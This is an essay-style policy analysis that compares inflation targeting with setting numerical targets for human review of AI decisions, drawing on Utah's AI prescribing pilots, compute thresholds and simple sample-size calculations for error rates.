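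Central banks have also had to choose whether to target a final outcome, such as inflation, or something intermediate, such as the money supply. Alan Taylor lists this among the basic decisions in designing a monetary mandate in *Getting the right directions*, a speech he gave as a member of the Bank of England's policy committee. A review rate is an intermediate target. Officials can observe it at once and a company can hit it exactly, which was also the appeal of money growth, but it is useful only while it remains linked to the outcome. The link between money and inflation broke down in the United States in the 1980s, and the link between review and control could break down when the AI becomes too fast, or too good, for reviewers to follow.

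The compute thresholds have the same weakness. Developers keep getting more ability out of the same number of operations, so a model trained with just under 10²⁶ operations today can do more than one trained with that many in 2023. A fixed threshold therefore doesn't keep up with changes in the group of models it was meant to single out.

An outcome measure for human control would have to test whether people can still change what happens. A regulator could plant known errors among the cases a physician reviews and count how many the physician catches. It could also order a hospital to run without its AI for a day, or check how often a reviewer's objection reverses a decision. Each of these tests takes more work than counting signatures, and none of them can measure human control across a whole economy.

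### Expectations and the power to act

An inflation target that people believe in is partly self-fulfilling, because wage bargains that assume 2 percent inflation help to produce it.

A target for human control of AI would have only a weaker version of this effect. Suppose checking a prescription costs $5. A company that expects its competitors to stop checking will be tempted to stop too, because otherwise it has to charge $5 more than they do. If it expects the state to make everyone check, it loses nothing by complying. With a credible target, companies can therefore keep to a standard that each would abandon on its own. But someone has to keep enforcing the rule, because expecting enforcement does not make checking cheaper or more attractive in itself, whereas expecting 2 percent inflation does make a 2 percent raise more attractive.

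Expectations may matter more over a longer period. Medical students who expect physicians to keep reviewing AI decisions have a reason to learn how to do so. If they expect review to disappear within five years, fewer will learn, and by then there may be too few competent reviewers to continue it. A human-control target could plausibly help fulfil itself in this way, although it would take years rather than the months a wage bargain takes.

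An inflation target also needs someone able to hit it. Conversable Economist's *New Zealand the Birthplace of Inflation Targeting* (2025) describes how New Zealand's politicians set a single goal and left the central bank to pursue it.

Utah's office is in some ways better placed than a central bank. It can end an agreement at any time and for any reason, and a severe injury to a patient triggers an immediate return to full human review. These changes don't take six to eight quarters to have an effect, as monetary policy does. However, the office controls only whether review happens, not whether it is effective, and even for that it depends on others to report problems. The state's medical board has raised concerns with the office about supervision of the prescribing pilots.

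Anthropic can keep its promise to wait 14 days because it decides how to use its own models, but it may later prefer not to. Barro and Gordon's model describes this temptation. The promise is easy to make but may be much harder to keep when a competitor is about to overtake the company and the new model is sitting idle. New Zealand addressed this problem by signing a public contract with its central bank governor, who could lose his job. The only penalty for abandoning a voluntary experiment is damage to the company's reputation, which is presumably one reason Amodei wants a law.

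No one can be made responsible for meeting a target that covers society as a whole. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* points out that humanity has no central authority, no explicit objectives and no mechanism designed to keep it on course. A government might announce that people should keep 80 percent of their present influence over culture, but no agency could raise the figure if it fell to 70. In this respect, the comparison with inflation holds only for one task in one state, not for the worry about society as a whole that led people to want a target.

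### Contracts and copying

Early targets for human control of AI are still easy to change because few people have made plans that depend on them. They will become harder to change if the pilots grow. Suppose a company handles 10,000 renewals a month and a physician takes two minutes to review each one. Reviewing 10 percent takes about 33 hours, or roughly one week of a physician's time. Reviewing all of them takes about 333 hours, the work of two full-time physicians. A company that has set its prices, hired its staff and raised money on the assumption of 10 percent will oppose any proposal to return to 100 percent.

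Once an early target for human control of AI is set, lowering it would probably be easier than raising it again. A company can cut its review rate the next morning and save money, but to raise the rate it must find and train reviewers, who may have left for other work. Political pressure would also be uneven. A change in an inflation target benefits lenders at borrowers' expense or the reverse, so there are organized interests on both sides. The people who would benefit from more review are mostly patients who do not know that an error is coming, so they are poorly placed to lobby for it.

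Utah has limited this in its agreements. A participating company acquires no property right or licence, so it cannot claim compensation when a pilot ends. When an agreement expires, the ordinary rule applies again. In Canada's renewals, by contrast, everyone expects the 2 percent target to continue unless someone makes a case against it.

Legion's agreement already copies Doctronic's figures of 250 and 1,000, although the two companies renew different medicines for different patients, and nothing in the state's summary suggests a new calculation. Reusing a figure is convenient because an official has less to explain if a colleague approved it last year. In slides, the State of Utah asks outside experts to help evaluate about 40 new pilot proposals, so officials will have many more opportunities to reuse a number.

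Nolla's figures of 100 and 500 show that Utah does not automatically copy earlier numbers. Physicians check fewer patients in advance for Nolla than for Doctronic, even though Nolla's AI starts new treatments, which the state considers riskier than renewing old ones. That may be justified, because acne creams do little harm compared with some of the medicines on Doctronic's list, and the state requires two physicians instead of one. Without a published reason, an outsider can't tell whether 100 reflects the lower danger of the medicines or just a different company's proposal.

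No country appears to have borrowed another's number for human control so far, but the compute thresholds suggest how it might happen. American states took 10²⁶ from a federal order while the European Union settled on 10²⁵, and each figure spread or persisted where it had some official standing. Central banks agreed to have inflation targets before they agreed on 2 percent. Governments may likewise agree on human review of AI decisions long before they agree on how many decisions people should review. They may then adopt whatever figure already has official standing somewhere.

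### Too low or too high

A number that starts as a minimum can become the norm. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that a federal AI law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with the law. Both provisions would help, but if a hospital reviews 40 percent of its AI's decisions when the law requires only 10 percent, its finance director will eventually question the extra reviews. Its managers would also rather defend following the official standard than setting their own if something goes wrong.

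The history of inflation targets gives some reason to expect that people will settle near the limit of what an early target for human control of AI allows. In most years after 1990, New Zealanders expected inflation close to the top of the target band. People tend to focus on a figure that marks the limit of what is acceptable, and with human control of AI, staying at that limit also costs the least.

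A target can also be too high. An Illinois law of 2025, as summarized by the Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board, allows licensed therapists to use AI only if they review and approve any therapeutic output, which is in effect a target of 100 percent. This suits a therapist who uses AI to draft a few exercises for clients. But a service that answered thousands of messages a day could not operate unless its therapists approved messages unread, and if it could not operate, some of its users might turn to a general chatbot that no therapist supervises. An official target so far from what anyone achieves is likely to lose its authority, as Britain's money targets did.

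An early target that is somewhat too strict is safer than one that is too lax, provided that reviewers have time to do the work. People can see when a rule is too strict, because companies complain and patients wait. When a rule is too lax, the harm may be a slow loss of skill and influence of the kind that *Memetic Capture* describes, which nobody experiences as a loss. Companies also have more reason to push for the removal of a strict rule than a lax one. But a rule so strict that reviewers can only pretend to follow it is worse than a modest one, because it produces records of human control where there is none.

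### Ways to set a number

Publishing reasons costs the least of the available safeguards. New Zealand's first agreement contained no argument for 0 to 2 percent, which left participants free to remember its origins differently decades later. A reason also tells successors when a number has expired. Utah's 250 could have come from a simple calculation. If an AI makes a harmful error in a share p of cases, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 percent sure that the true rate is below p, a regulator needs enough error-free cases to push that chance down to 5 percent:

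n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

Ruling out an error rate above 1 percent takes a clean record in about 300 cases. Of the numbers in use, 100 clean cases rule out an error rate above 3 percent, 250 rule out one above 1.2 percent, and 1,250 rule out one above about 0.24 percent. These figures assume that each patient is an independent case and that the reviewers catch every error, so the true assurance is weaker. But with the error rates stated, someone who disagreed with 250 could argue about whether 1.2 percent is low enough for heart medicines, and would probably conclude that a higher rate is acceptable for acne creams. Officials may dislike publishing such figures because they would have to admit to tolerating some harm.

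A fixed review date creates different problems, since someone must do the review and companies must plan around uncertainty. Canada's five years would be too long for a technology that changes this quickly, while Utah's 12 months may be too short. About three months after Doctronic's system went live, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the pilot was still in its first stage, with no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefits, because the company would measure most of those later. A review held before the evidence arrives will tend to renew the existing arrangement. The date matters less than what happens if the reviewers do nothing. Under Utah's rules, the ordinary requirement for a human prescriber then returns, so supporters of less human control have to make their case again. Central banks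 struggle to find a good time to change their targets, and a default like this removes part of that difficulty.

Officials can also state in advance what evidence would change the number. Utah already allows less review when agreement rates are high enough and restores full review after serious harm. A company that misses a benchmark stops advancing. New Zealand's Reserve Bank learned that the details matter when its first agreement called for new negotiations after certain shocks. Utah avoids such bargaining because its return to full review is automatic. But companies must report the injuries that would end their autonomy, which gives them a motive not to recognize those injuries. Penalizing late reports and taking complaints directly from patients and pharmacists would reduce this problem.

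A band, such as reviewing 10 to 30 percent of decisions, is probably the least useful form of target here. Central banks use bands because inflation moves for reasons they do not control, but a company controls its review rate exactly and would choose 10 percent. A band makes more sense for an outcome that varies by chance from month to month, such as the share of planted errors that reviewers catch.

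The remaining option is to set no number yet. This avoids giving official standing to a poor one and leaves time to develop better measures. In the meantime, companies will set the level of human control by deciding each month what to automate. If a government waits until 2031 to ask what degree of human control is normal, the answer will be whatever degree remains. Similarly, New Zealand's ministers found in 2002 that the easiest midpoint to adopt for the inflation target was the inflation rate the country already had.

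### Whether to start with a rough number

The best argument for setting targets early is New Zealand's example. Its officials set a rough band before most of the research on inflation targets existed, a point *Inflation targets practice ahead of theory* (2025), published by Sweden's central bank, makes in its title. They could not have designed a better band by thinking for another five years, because much of what they lacked was experience of running one. Within seven years they had learned that the band was too narrow and widened it, with little damage to expectations. Utah has already learned a similar lesson on a smaller scale with Doctronic's 250, whose meaning it revised within little more than a year.

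Setting a number early also makes someone responsible for meeting it. Before 1988 the Reserve Bank wanted lower inflation in general, and no outsider could say whether it had failed. Similarly, if a hospital promises "appropriate human oversight" of its AI, outsiders can't tell whether it has kept that promise.

Anyone who looks only at the early target that lasted will overrate early targets. New Zealand's number was rough, but the country had a price index, a central bank with real power over prices, and a law under which the governor could lose his job. Without these, the inflation target would have been closer to the money targets of the 1970s and 1980s, which were also practical numbers that officials adopted before there was a settled theory. Those targets are less famous because they failed.

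How much the target itself achieved is also uncertain, since Australia reduced its inflation over the same period without one. A failed target for human control of AI may do more harm than a failed monetary target. Few households noticed when the Federal Reserve dropped its M1 target, but people who trust an official figure for human control may stop checking for themselves. A central bank that lets inflation reach 9 percent can bring it down again in a few years, though painfully, whereas *Reframing AI Loss of Control* warns that in extreme cases lost control could not be recovered.

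These objections apply much more strongly to a numerical target for society than to one for a single task. In prescribing, a regulator can count the cases, plant errors, stop the system and go back to physicians while there are still enough of them. A rough target is worth having there, set on the strict side of what reviewers can manage, with published reasoning and an expiry date after which the old rule returns. No one can yet say what a target for people's influence over the economy or culture would measure or who would be responsible for it, and setting one would mostly create an impression of control.

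Governments could collect baselines now without turning them into targets. They could record how many benefit claims a person decides, how many court filings a lawyer reads in full, and how often an official overrules an AI recommendation and what happens next. Someone may later treat these figures as the right ones, as the British government did with bank lending in 1967. But governments should find it hard to reconstruct in 2036 how people and machines divided the work in 2026, even if they wait for better theory before setting targets.
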